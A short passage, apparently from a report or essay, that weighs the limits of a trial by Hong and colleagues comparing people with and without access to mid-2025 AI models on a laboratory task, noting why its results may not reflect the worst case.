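The five conditions apply to this trial as well. It covers mid-2025 models, the open web, ordinary chat by people with four hours of training, about 156 hours of work per person, and the summer of 2025. Nobody fine-tuned a model on missing papers, and the trial compared people who had a model with people who didn't, so it doesn't show what unseen text would add to a model. The models are now well over a year old, and a newer one might make fewer of the mistakes that held people back. But the task was also easier than a real project in some ways, because participants got their laboratory and materials for free and never had to join the steps together. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable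 estimate of the worst case.
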